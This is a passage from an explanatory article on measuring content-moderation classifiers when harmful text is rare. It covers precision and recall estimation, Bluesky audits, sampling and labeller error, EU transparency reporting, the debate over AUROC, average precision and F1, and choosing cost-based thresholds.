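To estimate precision, reviewers label a random sample of the flagged messages and calculate the share that is harmful. In the running example, a sample of 1,000 flags would contain about 74 harmful messages, and with sampling variation the estimate would usually fall between 5.8% and 9.1%. The company can get this estimate from its reviewers' decisions with little extra work. Recall also depends on the harmful messages that the screen missed, so estimating it requires a random sample of all messages, flagged or not.

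Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, measured precision and recall on Bluesky, which publishes its posts and moderation labels as public streams. They sampled 1,000 posts that Bluesky's own moderation service had labelled in 2025 as pornographic, rude, threatening and so on, and another 1,000 posts at random. Two of the researchers judged each post safe or unsafe under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 837 of the labelled posts unsafe, a precision of 83.7%. They judged 27 of the random posts unsafe, and Bluesky had labelled six of those, a recall of 22.2%.

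Bluesky had labelled six of the 27 unsafe posts, which is consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 9% to 42%. This figure also combines the results of two systems. Software applies most labels for sexual images, graphic images and self-harm, typically within seconds, while people apply those for rudeness, threats and intolerance, typically after a week or more. Software had caught six of the ten unsafe posts of the kinds it handles. Bluesky had labelled none of the other 17, probably because moderators mostly see such posts only when somebody reports them.

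The measured precision may also differ from the precision across all the posts Bluesky labels. The researchers drew about 111 posts from each of nine labels so that rare labels would be represented, but Bluesky applies the labels at very different rates.

| Label | Posts collected with this label, 2025 | Precision in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Porn | 7,360,828 | 100% |
| Sexual | 2,243,593 | 85.6% |
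| Nudity | 271,246 | 93.7% |
| Rude | 219,712 | 50.9% |
| Sexual art | 134,942 | 95.5% |
| Graphic media | 93,788 | 80.2% |
| Intolerant | 38,021 | 66.7% |
| Threat | 11,640 | 89.2% |
| Self-harm | 10,187 | 91.9% |

Weighting each label's precision by the number of posts with that label raises the average from 83.7% to about 95%. The weighted average describes a typical Bluesky label, which is usually "porn". The unweighted average counts the threat and porn labels equally, though Bluesky applies the porn label more than 600 times as often.

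Some of Bluesky's apparent mistakes may be errors by the auditors, who judged each reply without seeing the conversation around it. Nearly all of the posts labelled rude were replies. The auditors agreed with Bluesky on 90.9% of posts that started a thread and on 71.5% of replies.

A related paper by several of the same researchers shows that a difference of three posts can cut the recall almost in half. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) also found 27 unsafe posts in a random 1,000. Bluesky had labelled six of them, which gives a recall of 22%, but the paper reports 12%. Its recall figures for Bluesky and four AI models all fit a count of 24 unsafe posts, three of which Bluesky had labelled. Perhaps the researchers left out a few posts that the models couldn't process.

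A better estimate uses the total number of Bluesky's labels, which anyone can count. Majumdar's team collected 1.14 billion posts and 11.9 million labels from March to December 2025, so Bluesky labelled about 1.04% of posts. If 95% of those labels are right, about 1% of all posts are unsafe and labelled. Of the 994 unlabelled posts in the random sample, 21 (2.1%) were unsafe. Recall is then about 1.0 / 3.1, or 32%, with a plausible range of roughly 24% to 43%. This estimate is slightly high because some posts carry more than one label, but its range is much narrower than 9% to 42% because the random sample is now needed only to estimate how many unsafe posts Bluesky missed.

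### How many labels it takes

To estimate an 80% recall to within about eight percentage points, a company needs roughly 100 harmful messages. At a base rate of 0.1%, finding 100 takes about 100,000 random messages. One person reading 100 an hour would need 1,000 hours, or half a working year.

Even when reviewers already know that the flagged messages include 800 harmful ones, they still have to read many unflagged messages to estimate recall. In the example, only 200 of the 989,210 unflagged messages are harmful, about one in 4,950, so a random sample of 5,000 contains about one on average.

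| Harmful messages found in 5,000 checks | Probability | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 198 | 80% |
| 2 | 19% | 396 | 67% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 594 or more | 57% or less |

The screen's true recall is 80% in every row. More than a third of the time, a company that ran these checks would find no missed harmful text and could report that its screen misses nothing.

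A more careful company would apply the "rule of three". If n checks find no cases, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Here the limit is 3/5,000, which allows for up to 594 missed messages, so the company could claim only that recall is at least 57%. To estimate the number of misses to within 20%, it would need to find about 100 of them, which would mean reading half of the unflagged messages.

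### Reading more where harm is likely

Most of the harmful messages that the example screen misses score higher than ordinary text. Of the 200 misses, 150 are among the 90,060 messages just below the threshold, and the other 50 are scattered among the remaining 899,150. Reviewers can therefore read a larger share of the higher-scoring messages than of the rest and correct for the difference. If they read one in 30 of the messages in a band of scores, each harmful message they find there counts as 30.

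Suppose the company can afford 5,000 labels and divides them like this:

| Score band | Messages | Labelled | Harmful found | Each counts as | Estimated harmful | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,790 | 1,000 | 74 | 10.8 | 798 | 800 |
| Just below the threshold | 90,060 | 3,000 | 5 | 30 | 150 | 150 |
| Lowest scores | 899,150 | 1,000 | 0 | 899 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 79 | | 948 | 1,000 |

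Estimated recall is 798 / 948, or 84%, which is close to the true 80%. Labeling 5,000 random messages instead would have found about five harmful ones, too few for a useful estimate. The weighted estimate still depends heavily on the five harmful messages found in the middle band. The sample could easily have contained two or nine, which would have given a recall of 93% or 75%.

The method fails in the lowest band. A sample of 1,000 from that band has only about a 5% chance of including any of its 50 harmful messages. Usually the company finds none there and slightly overestimates recall. When the sample does include one, that message counts as 899, and the estimated recall drops to 43%. The estimated number of harmful messages is correct on average, but no single sample gives a sensible number for this band. By the rule of three, if 1,000 checks find nothing, the band could still contain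 up to about 2,700 harmful messages.

Harmful content that scores low is often of a kind the classifier never learned, such as the colour code for self-harm that one Ash user invented. Singh's team studied what causes such misses in Bluesky's automated labels. Bluesky sends images to Hive, a commercial classifier that scores them on about a hundred visual categories, and then applies fixed rules to the scores. For example, a self-harm score of 0.96 or more triggers the self-harm label.

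For each of 336 labelled posts with a single image, the researchers searched 40 million random posts for the most similar unlabelled one. They ran these matches through Hive and a published version of Bluesky's rules, which flagged 47 of them. The researchers read the other 289 and judged 36 unsafe. Of these, 22 had scored fairly near a threshold, and the other 14 had scored high only in categories that the rules ignore. Reading more posts near the thresholds would find misses like the 22 but probably not ones like the 14.

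Searching for posts similar to ones already moderated is an efficient way to find missed harm. In the benchmark that Majumdar's team built, 34.6% of the unlabelled posts most similar to moderated ones were unsafe, compared with 2.7% of random posts. But nobody knows how likely each unsafe post was to be picked, so the results can't be weighted to estimate recall. Singh and colleagues found that 36 of 336 similar posts, or 10.7%, were missed harm. This is not the share of harmful posts that Bluesky missed, so it doesn't support their claim that 10.7% is a lower bound on the recall lost for automated labels.

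### Correcting an enriched test set

Because random samples contain so little harmful text, developers usually test on a set enriched with it. Suppose such a set has 1,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless messages. The example screen flags 800 of the harmful messages and 90 of the harmless ones, so its precision on this set is 800 / 890, or 89.9%. Its precision in the example traffic is 7.4%.

We can correct the precision figure by putting the test set's recall (80%) and false positive rate (90 / 9,000, or 1%) into the precision formula with the real base rate. A shortcut is to scale up the false flags to match the traffic. The test set has nine harmless messages for every harmful one, and the traffic has 999, which is 111 times as many. Multiplying the 90 false flags by 111 gives 9,990, so precision is 800 / (800 + 9,990), or 7.4%.

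Some developers instead discard examples until the test set has the same base rate as the traffic. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* recommends keeping every example and using the formula. The researchers tested an image classifier that had to find agamas, a kind of lizard, which made up 0.1% of the images. To measure its precision at a base rate of 1%, they discarded random images of other things until 5,000 images were left, and did this 30 times. The resulting precision-recall curves varied considerably, only because different images were kept each time.

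They also proved that, at any base rate, the error in the corrected precision, in percentage points, is at most the larger of the relative errors, in percent, in recall and the false positive rate. If recall is 60% give or take 6 points, and the false positive rate is 0.1% give or take 0.01 points, both have a relative error of up to 10%, so precision is within 10 points of the estimate. If the false positive rate could be off by 0.05 points, the limit is 50 points, which is too loose to be much use. In a test set with 10,000 harmless messages, five more or fewer false flags would shift the false positive rate by that much.

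### Two current benchmarks

Published benchmark results often omit the figures needed for the correction. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two downloadable models that judge text against a written policy. The larger model's F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall, was 82.9% on a moderation test set that OpenAI released in 2022 and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a set of user messages to a chatbot. The report doesn't give precision and recall separately, or the share of harmful items in either set.

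The missing share of harmful test items greatly affects the precision to expect when harmful text is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that precision and recall were both 82.9%. If 30% of the test items were harmful, the false positive rate would be 7.3%, and precision at a base rate of 0.1% would be 1.1%. If only 5% were harmful, the false positive rate would be 0.9%, and precision at the same base rate would be 8.4%. The same score could therefore mean reviewing about 12 flagged messages for each harmful one found, or about 90.

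Majumdar's team published enough data to make the correction for their benchmark, ModerationBench. It has four sets of 1,000 Bluesky posts: random posts, posts that Bluesky had moderated, unmoderated posts similar to those, and posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. The researchers gave several AI models the full Bluesky policy and asked them to judge each post. The table below shows the results for Google's Gemini 3.5, which did best on the random posts. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

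| Set of posts | Share unsafe | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | Precision corrected to a 2.7% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 67% | 55% | 1.5% | 55% |
| Similar to moderated | 34.6% | 87% | 80% | 11.5% | 17% |
| Moderated by Bluesky | 83.7% | 97% | 88% | 68% | 4% |

On the moderated posts, a precision of 88% is barely better than the 83.7% that flagging everything would give. On random posts, a precision of 55% is about 20 times the base rate, so the model is far more useful there even though its precision is lower.

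If the correction had worked, the corrected values in the last column would agree, but they range from 4% to 55%. The cause is not the formula but the harmless posts in these sets, which differ from those in the traffic, as in the earlier example with crude messages. The harmless posts in the moderated set are ones that Bluesky had labelled by mistake, so they were already borderline, and Gemini 3.5 flagged about two thirds of them. The organisations' posts have the opposite problem. No model flagged any of those 1,000 posts, so a developer who used them as the harmless half of a test set would report a precision of 100%.

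A company can avoid this by taking its harmless examples from its own traffic. That takes little work when harm is rary, because 10,000 random messages at a base rate of 0.1% contain only about ten harmful ones, which reviewers can look for among the messages the classifier flags. Finding representative harmful examples is harder. Gemini 3.5 caught 97% of the unsafe posts that Bluesky had already found but only 67% of the unsafe posts in the random sample. Any collection of known harm has the same bias toward examples that are easier to catch.

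### Precision on live traffic

Once a screen is running, the company can measure precision directly from its flags. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, which describes how a model was built and tested, for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) describes such openness as rare in this field. The card has a section on precision in live use, which ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) summarises as saying that precision on a held-out test set can be very different from precision on real-world traffic.

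OpenAI compared the classifier with its existing tool on user-uploaded images. It estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the number of correct flags stays the same and the total number of flags falls to 52% of its previous level, precision rises by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9. This is consistent with OpenAI's report that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

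This is a practical way to compare two screens because it doesn't require knowing the total number of abusive images. It doesn't measure either screen's recall, and a doubling of precision could be a rise from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 80%.

Two early testers of the classifier got different results. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The two companies have different traffic, fal counted only high-confidence flags, and a reviewer may confirm an image without banning anyone, so the gap may have little to do with how well the classifier works.

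### When the labellers make mistakes

All these estimates treat the human labels as correct. Suppose labellers recognise every harmful message but wrongly mark 0.5% of harmless ones as harmful, which would be careful work by most standards. In 100,000 random messages, they would correctly mark the 100 harmful messages and wrongly mark about 500 harmless ones. The base rate would appear to be 0.6% instead of 0.1%.

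Epidemiologists correct for this with a formula by Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for disease screening. If f is the share of harmless items that labellers mark as harmful, and s is the share of harmful items that they recognise, then

true base rate = (apparent base rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this is (0.6% − 0.5%) / (100% − 0.5%), or 0.1%. If the labellers recognised only 90% of the harmful messages, the apparent base rate would be 0.59%, and the formula would still give 0.1%.

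The formula requires a very accurate value of f. If the company took f to be 0.4%, it would calculate a base rate of 0.2%, twice the true value. If it took f to be 0.6%, the result would be slightly below zero. To tell 0.4% from 0.5% with any confidence, the company would need about 20,000 messages known for certain to be harmless.

Labelling errors distort measured recall far more than measured precision. In the same 100,000 messages, the example screen flags 80 of the 100 harmful messages and, if its errors are unrelated to the labellers' errors, about five of the 500 harmless ones mislabelled as harmful. Its recall would appear to be 85 / 600, or 14%, when it is really 80%. Among the 10,790 messages it flags in the full million, the labellers would wrongly mark about 50 harmless ones as harmful, raising the apparent precision only from 7.4% to 7.9%. The effect on precision is probably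 larger in practice, because flagged harmless messages are harder to judge than ordinary ones.

The 5,000 checks of unflagged messages would suffer most. They would turn up one real miss on average and 25 false ones.

Having three people judge every message, as in the Twitter audit, would nearly eliminate these errors only if the labellers erred independently. Labellers tend to misjudge the same ambiguous messages, and agreement in that audit was only moderate. It takes less work to have a more careful reviewer reread only the messages that the first labeller marked as harmful, about 26 of the 5,000 checked. Rereading doesn't recover harmful messages that the first labeller dismissed, but that error is smaller, since overlooking one harmful message in ten lowers the count of misses by only a tenth.

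The Bluesky recall of 22.2% has the same weakness. If the researchers had wrongly judged even 1% of the harmless random posts unsafe, about ten of the 27 unsafe posts would be errors, and recall would be six out of 17, or 35%. The two main annotators agreed on 91% of the posts in the audit, but that figure doesn't measure how often both were wrong.

### What the EU makes platforms publish

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services that use automated moderation tools to describe them, state their precise purposes, and report indicators of their accuracy and possible rate of error, along with any safeguards. Very large platforms and search engines must report twice a year and other services once, according to the European Commission's *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*. The European Commission's *Commission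 Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) adds standard templates, with a section for accuracy indicators. Services had to start collecting data for the templates in July 2025, and the first reports using them were due in early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations*.

Stricter duties now apply to more companies. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, and the law firm Pinsent Masons says this status requires annual independent audits.

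Readers can't assume that an error rate in such a report is the share of wrong flags unless the company states the numerator and denominator. Suppose a platform automatically removed all 10,790 flagged messages in the running example. If users appealed 2% of the 9,990 wrong removals and won half of those appeals, the platform would reverse about 100 decisions. It could then accurately report that it had reversed 0.9% of its automated removals, even though 92.6% of them were wrong. An overall accuracy of 99% would be no more informative, for the reasons given at the start.

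Counts of actions are also hard to interpret. OpenAI explains in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that it may take several actions on one piece of content, reports each separately, and counts warnings as suspensions of service. It sorts the notices it receives by the alleged violation, even when its reviewers found a different violation or none. The letter mentions human oversight of automated tools but gives no error rate, because the figures are in separate spreadsheets. OpenAI also warns that the data may not be comparable across services or reporting periods.

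Outsiders cannot calculate recall from a company's count of the content it acted on, because that count excludes the harmful content it left up. They could estimate Bluesky's recall only because the network also publishes the posts that its moderators took no action on.

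## Single-number scores and the dispute over them

Researchers comparing classifiers usually want a single number for each that covers all thresholds. The two most common are average precision and the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). For the example classifier, AUROC is 0.96 at any base rate, while average precision is 0.36 in the example traffic and 0.96 on a balanced test set. Researchers have argued for more than ten years about which is better when positives are rare.

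### Two areas from the same five thresholds

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Setting the threshold at the score of each harmful message in turn gives one false positive rate and one precision per message. AUROC is 1 minus the average of those false positive rates, and average precision is the average of those precisions.

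In the running example, the highest-scoring 40% of harmful messages fall where the false positive rate is between 0 and 0.02%, or 0.01% on average. The table gives this average for each group of harmful messages, along with the average multiplied by the group's share of all harmful messages.

| Harmful messages, highest scores first | Average false positive rate | Subtracted from AUROC | Added to average precision, base rate 0.1% | Added to average precision, base rate 50% |
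|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40% | 0.01% | 0.00004 | 0.267 | 0.400 |
| Next 20% | 0.06% | 0.0001 | 0.075 | 0.200 |
| Next 20% | 0.55% | 0.0011 | 0.015 | 0.198 |
| Next 15% | 5.5% | 0.0083 | 0.001 | 0.136 |
| Last 5% | 55% | 0.0275 | 0.00005 | 0.025 |
| Total | | 0.037 | 0.36 | 0.96 |

AUROC is therefore 1 − 0.037, or 0.963. The calculation doesn't use the base rate, so the result is the same for any mix of harmful and harmless messages.

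AUROC and average precision mostly reflect opposite ends of the classifier's ranking. In the example traffic, the lowest-ranked 5% of harmful messages cause about three quarters of the shortfall in AUROC, while the highest-ranked 40% supply about three quarters of the average precision.

### The case for precision-recall scores

Saito and Rehmsmeier point out that the ROC plot doesn't show how many flags are right, which the person acting on them needs to know. They simulated a classifier on 1,000 positives, first with 1,000 negatives and then with 10,000. At one threshold, it found 500 positives and flagged 16% of the negatives in both cases, producing 160 false flags with 1,000 negatives and 1,600 with 10,000. Precision fell from about 75% to about 25%, but the point on the ROC plot did not move. They argue that viewers see a small false positive rate and wrongly conclude that the classifier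 is reliable.

Their other argument concerns the top of the ranking. They simulated two classifiers, here called E (early) and L (late), both with an AUROC of 0.8. E ranks many positives at the very top. L mixes positives with negatives there but leaves few positives near the bottom. With 10,000 negatives, their score distributions imply that E flags about 16 negatives to reach 20% recall, while L flags about 540. Average precision is about 0.51 for E and 0.23 for L.

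They also retested programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate other genes. On data with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, a program called RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.886, but its area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a larger area under the precision-recall curve, 0.106. A biologist who could check only the top candidates would have done better with MiRFinder.

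The simulations show that a ROC plot can look good when most flags are wrong. They don't show that average precision is better for choosing between two classifiers on the same data, because the base rate is the same for both. Saito and Rehmsmeier mainly recommended looking at the precision-recall plot, but many later papers turned this into a rule about which area under the curve to use. *VAE-Inf* (2026) credits them with demonstrating that the precision-recall area is more informative when positives are very rare, and *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still calls AUROC potentially "deceptive" in that situation.

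### The reply: which mistakes a score rewards

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the rule that AUPRC is the better metric when classes are imbalanced. They found 424 papers that state the rule. Of these, 167 cite no source for it, and another 135 cite only works that don't make the claim. The work most often miscited is by Davis and Goadrich, who compared the curves, not the areas under them.

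Their first theorem relates the two scores. Both are computed from an average of the false positive rate over thresholds set at the classifier's scores for the positive items. Average precision also divides each rate by the share of all items flagged at that threshold and multiplies it by the share of items that are negative, which is the same for every classifier on the same data. This gives the share of flags at that threshold that are wrong. A strict threshold flags few items, so each false positive there counts for more.

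AUROC and average precision therefore favor different improvements to a ranking. In the list of ten messages used earlier to draw a curve, H H N H N N N H N N, a harmless message sits directly above a harmful one at ranks 3 and 4 and again at ranks 7 and 8. Swapping either pair raises AUROC from 0.79 to 0.83. Average precision rises by 0.063 if the higher pair is swapped and by 0.018 if the lower pair is. In the million messages, a swap near the strictest threshold adds about 12,000 times as much average precision as one near the threshold for 95% recall.

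McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter, not on rarity alone. They recommend average precision when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups isn't an issue, as in choosing molecules for laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC when nobody yet knows how the classifier will be used, or when misses are serious errors, as in cancer screening.

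AUROC is a poor measure for a suicide screen when harm is rare, even though the task seems to resemble cancer screening. Suppose an improvement halves the example screen's false positive rate at 80% recall, from 1% to 0.5%. Reviewers would find the same 800 harmful messages by reading 5,795 flags instead of 10,790, yet AUROC would rise only from 0.963 to 0.964. Suppose a different improvement moves the lowest-scoring 5% of harmful messages up among the top half of the harmless ones. No team would benefit, because finding them all would still mean reading half a million messages, but AUROC would rise from 0.963 to 0.975, a gain 14 times as large. Average precision would rise by about 0.013 for the first improvement and by almost nothing for the second.

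Rarity matters when the number of reviewers is also limited, because the team can then use only thresholds near the top of the list. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of screening for a heart condition, uses average precision partly because a screening tool operates at the top of the ranked list.

### Defences of AUROC

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, answer Saito and Rehmsmeier. They simulated classifiers on 10,000 items with base rates of 1%, 10% and 50%. Each classifier's AUROC stayed constant across base rates, while its average precision changed greatly. In their view, AUROC measures something that doesn't depend on rarity, so it is not inflated on rare classes.

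For teams that care about the top of the list, they suggest computing the ROC area only up to a false positive rate of 10%. This partial area separates E from L and still doesn't change with the base rate. But a 10% limit is far too loose for a text screen, since it allows 99,900 false flags in the running example. It is also too loose for one of their own examples, a laboratory that can test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies and so can't have a false positive rate above about 0.1%.

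AUROC stays constant only if the extra harmless items resemble the existing ones. Richardson and colleagues also enlarged a real data set by repeating its lowest-scoring negative many times, and AUROC rose while average precision didn't change. If the example service gained a million requests for spreadsheet formulas, all scoring below every harmful message, AUROC would rise from 0.963 to 0.981, but reviewers would receive the same flags.

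Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reviewed 32 measures and found "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". They argue that AUROC measures how well a model separates two groups, but that no value of it shows the model is useful. For instance, a manager can't work out from the example classifier's AUROC of 0.963 whether to hire two reviewers or twenty. The paper also criticises average precision for mixing ranking with usefulness without stating how serious each kind of error is.

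### Groups in which harm is more common

Suppose half of the million messages come from group A and half from group B, and A sends 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones. The screen has the same recall and false positive rate in both groups at every threshold, so its AUROC is 0.963 in each. Its average precision is 0.45 for A and 0.14 for B because harmful messages are rarer in B. A reader could easily conclude from the lower figure that the screen works badly for group B.

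Sutariya and Petersen (2025) advise against such comparisons for this reason in *meval*, a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups of patients. Dividing the score by the base rate doesn't help. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports that quotient as an "enrichment ratio", which here would be about 247 for A and 696 for B, reversing the gap. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the base rate, dividing by it and rescaling. None of the three worked, because the effect of the base rate depends on the shape of each classifier's curve.

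The problem gets worse when developers use average precision to choose a model. McDermott and colleagues consider two groups and assume that the scores are accurate probabilities in the group with fewer positives. They prove that as the share of positives in that group approaches zero, the single swap in the ranking that would raise average precision most becomes certain to be between two texts from the other group.

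They tested this on two simulated groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and a starting AUROC of about 0.85. A program repeatedly made the change to the ranking that most raised either AUROC or average precision. When the target was AUROC, both groups improved together. When it was average precision, the group with more positives improved more, and in a version that shuffled scores at random, the other group's AUROC fell. Each group had only 100 or 200 members, so the group with the 1% base rate would have one or two positives.

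The evidence from real data is weaker. On four public data sets, divided by sex and by race, results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates. The bias towards the group with more positives grew with the gap in base rates (a rank correlation of 0.905), but the researchers call the effect mild. The gaps may be larger in text screening. In the Twitter audit, hateful tweets were more than five times as common in French as in Portuguese, so a company that tunes one multilingual classifier by its overall average precision should also check each language separately.

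Equal AUROCs don't guarantee equal treatment either. Sutariya and Petersen trained a model on chest X-rays and found no significant difference in AUROC between racial groups. But at a shared threshold, the share of sick patients the model wrongly labeled healthy differed significantly between the groups.

### F1 depends on the base rate and the threshold

The F1 score combines precision and recall at one threshold. It is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two values:

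F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = true positives / (true positives + (false positives + misses) / 2)

The second form shows why F1 depends on the base rate. It weights false flags and misses equally, and the number of false flags grows with the amount of harmless traffic. At the example threshold, F1 is 800 / (800 + 5,095), or 0.14. On a million messages, half of them harmful, the same threshold gives 0.88.

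| Recall at the threshold | F1 at a base rate of 0.1% | F1 at a base rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 60% | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| 100% | 0.002 | 0.67 |

A company that picks the threshold with the best F1 would get 95% recall on the balanced set and 40% on the example traffic, even though the classifier is the same and the company has not decided that missing a suicidal message matters less.

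Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, found the same pattern in simulated data, even with F1.5, a version of the score that gives recall more weight. Recall at the best threshold fell from 87% at a base rate of 30% to 43% at a base rate of 1%. They propose modified scores that keep recall from collapsing. Van Calster and colleagues judge F1 the worst of their 32 measures because it is the only one that fails both of their criteria. An incorrect set of probabilities can score higher than the correct one on F1, and the score mixes statistical quality with usefulness.

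A high F1 does not always show that a classifier can tell harmful messages from harmless ones. On balanced data, where half the messages are harmful, flagging every message gives an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than the example classifier's F1 on the same data at its strictest threshold.

### Rescaling precision so that the baseline stays still

In 2015, Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, proposed new axes that measure precision and recall against a screen that flags everything:

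- precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision)
- recall gain = (recall − π) / ((1 − π) × recall)

A precision equal to the base rate gives a gain of 0 and a precision of 100% gives a gain of 1, so the baseline is zero on every data set. The points for two thresholds can also be joined correctly by a straight line on these axes, unlike on the ordinary precision-recall plot.

Substituting the formula for precision makes π cancel, which leaves

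precision gain = 1 − false positive rate / recall

At the example threshold this score is 1 − 1% / 80%, or 0.9875, at any base rate, so it is useful for comparing data sets with different base rates. But a manager who mistook it for precision would expect nearly every flag to be right, when 92.6% of the flags in the example are wrong.

The model that ranks best often depends on which area is used. Flach and Kull compared 30 models on each of 886 tasks. The best model by area under the precision-recall curve differed from the best by area under the precision-recall-gain curve in 24% of the tasks, and from the best by AUROC in 29%.

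For very rare harm, the area under the gain curve has a serious flaw. At a base rate of 0.1%, a recall of 0.1% gives a recall gain of 0, and a recall of 1% gives 0.90. Nine tenths of the horizontal axis therefore covers the first ten of every 1,000 harmful messages. The area can also be undefined. If the top-scoring message is harmful and the test set has fewer than 1,000 harmful messages, the first flag takes recall past 0.1%, and the curve has no starting point. Sutariya and Petersen discovered this problem and propose a partial area that starts at a higher recall gain.

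The area also has no lower limit. *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for predicting where species live, reports that one model had a median area of 0.87 across species but −71.6 on the worst one. The paper reports medians because a few such scores would dominate an average.

### Scores that match the review team's question

A team with a fixed review budget needs to know its recall at that budget, and a team with a recall target needs to know its precision at that target. E and L show how much of this information the areas can leave out. These numbers are calculated from the same score distributions, with 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives.

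| | E | L |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average precision | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Recall with 500 reviews | 35% | 14% |
| Recall with 6,000 reviews | 85% | 94% |
| Precision at 90% recall | 12% | 17% |

E and L have the same AUROC, but average precision favours E. E finds more positives up to about 3,500 reviews, and L finds more after that, so E is the right choice for a team that can read 500 items but the wrong one for a team that must reach 90% recall.

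This also happens with models trained on real data. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares two models for predicting delays, with AUROCs of 0.7695 and 0.7471. At the smallest monthly review capacity, the model with the lower AUROC caught more cases.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, similarly match scores to decisions. When a team knows how many items it can act on, they recommend precision or recall at that number. Either works, because both rank classifiers in the same order at a fixed number of flags. When the number is unknown, they list AUROC and the precision-recall area as options. A company screening text usually knows at least a rough range. If it expects to read between 3,000 and 8,000 flags per million messages, it can compare recall at several budgets in that range, which also shows whether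 the classifiers' curves cross there.

Van Calster and colleagues object to fixed recall targets. They write that requiring at least 90% recall, though it sounds reasonable, can imply very different thresholds depending on the base rate and the false positive rate, so the requirement has no basis in decision theory. In the running example, moving from 80% to 95% recall takes 600 reviews for each extra harmful message caught, and at a base rate of 0.01% it takes about 6,000. A company that holds to 95% in both places is treating a missed message as ten times as bad in one as in the other, probably without meaning to. The objection applies to how a company picks its target. Once it has picked one, it still needs the precision at that recall to work out how many reviewers to hire.

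## Choosing a threshold: costs, reviewers and a second screen

A recall target implies a view of how bad a missed message is compared with a false flag, even if nobody at the company has stated one. In the running example, raising recall from 60% to 80% adds 45 false flags for each extra catch, and raising it from 80% to 95% adds 599. A company that stops at 80% is acting as if one miss were worse than 45 false flags but not as bad as 599. It could instead decide first how many false flags are as bad as one miss, then derive the threshold from that number.

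### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a message with a given score is harmful. Let F be the cost of flagging a harmless message and M the cost of missing a harmful one. If the company flags the message, it pays F when the message turns out to be harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it lets the message through, the expected cost is p × M. Flagging is at least as cheap when

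p × M ≥ (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p ≥ F / (F + M)

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false flag. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the company should flag any message with at least a 1 in 1,001 chance of being harmful, or about 0.1%. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9.1%.

The table applies both ratios to the example classifier. The second column gives the share of harmful messages among the additional messages that each looser threshold flags. The last two columns give the total cost of false flags and misses, with one false flag as the unit.

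| Recall | Harmful share of the added messages | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no screen) | | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 40% | 66.7% | 6,200 | 600,200 |
| 60% | 20.0% | **4,999** | 400,999 |
| 80% | 2.2% | 11,990 | 209,990 |
| 95% | 0.17% | 100,400 | **149,900** |
| 100% | 0.006% | 999,000 | 999,000 |

With a ratio of ten, the company should stop at 60% recall, because only 2.2% of the next messages it would flag are harmful, below the 9.1% cut-off. At 80% recall, it would be worse off than with no screen. With a ratio of 1,000, it should continue to 95% recall. At that ratio, a company without a classifier would do slightly better flagging every message than flagging none, because the 0.1% base rate is just above 1 in 1,001.

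A correct flag also takes at least some of a reviewer's time. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general version of the rule with a cost for each of the four outcomes. In the short version, M is what the company loses by missing a message instead of catching it, so the cost of handling the catch is already subtracted.

### What the rule takes for granted

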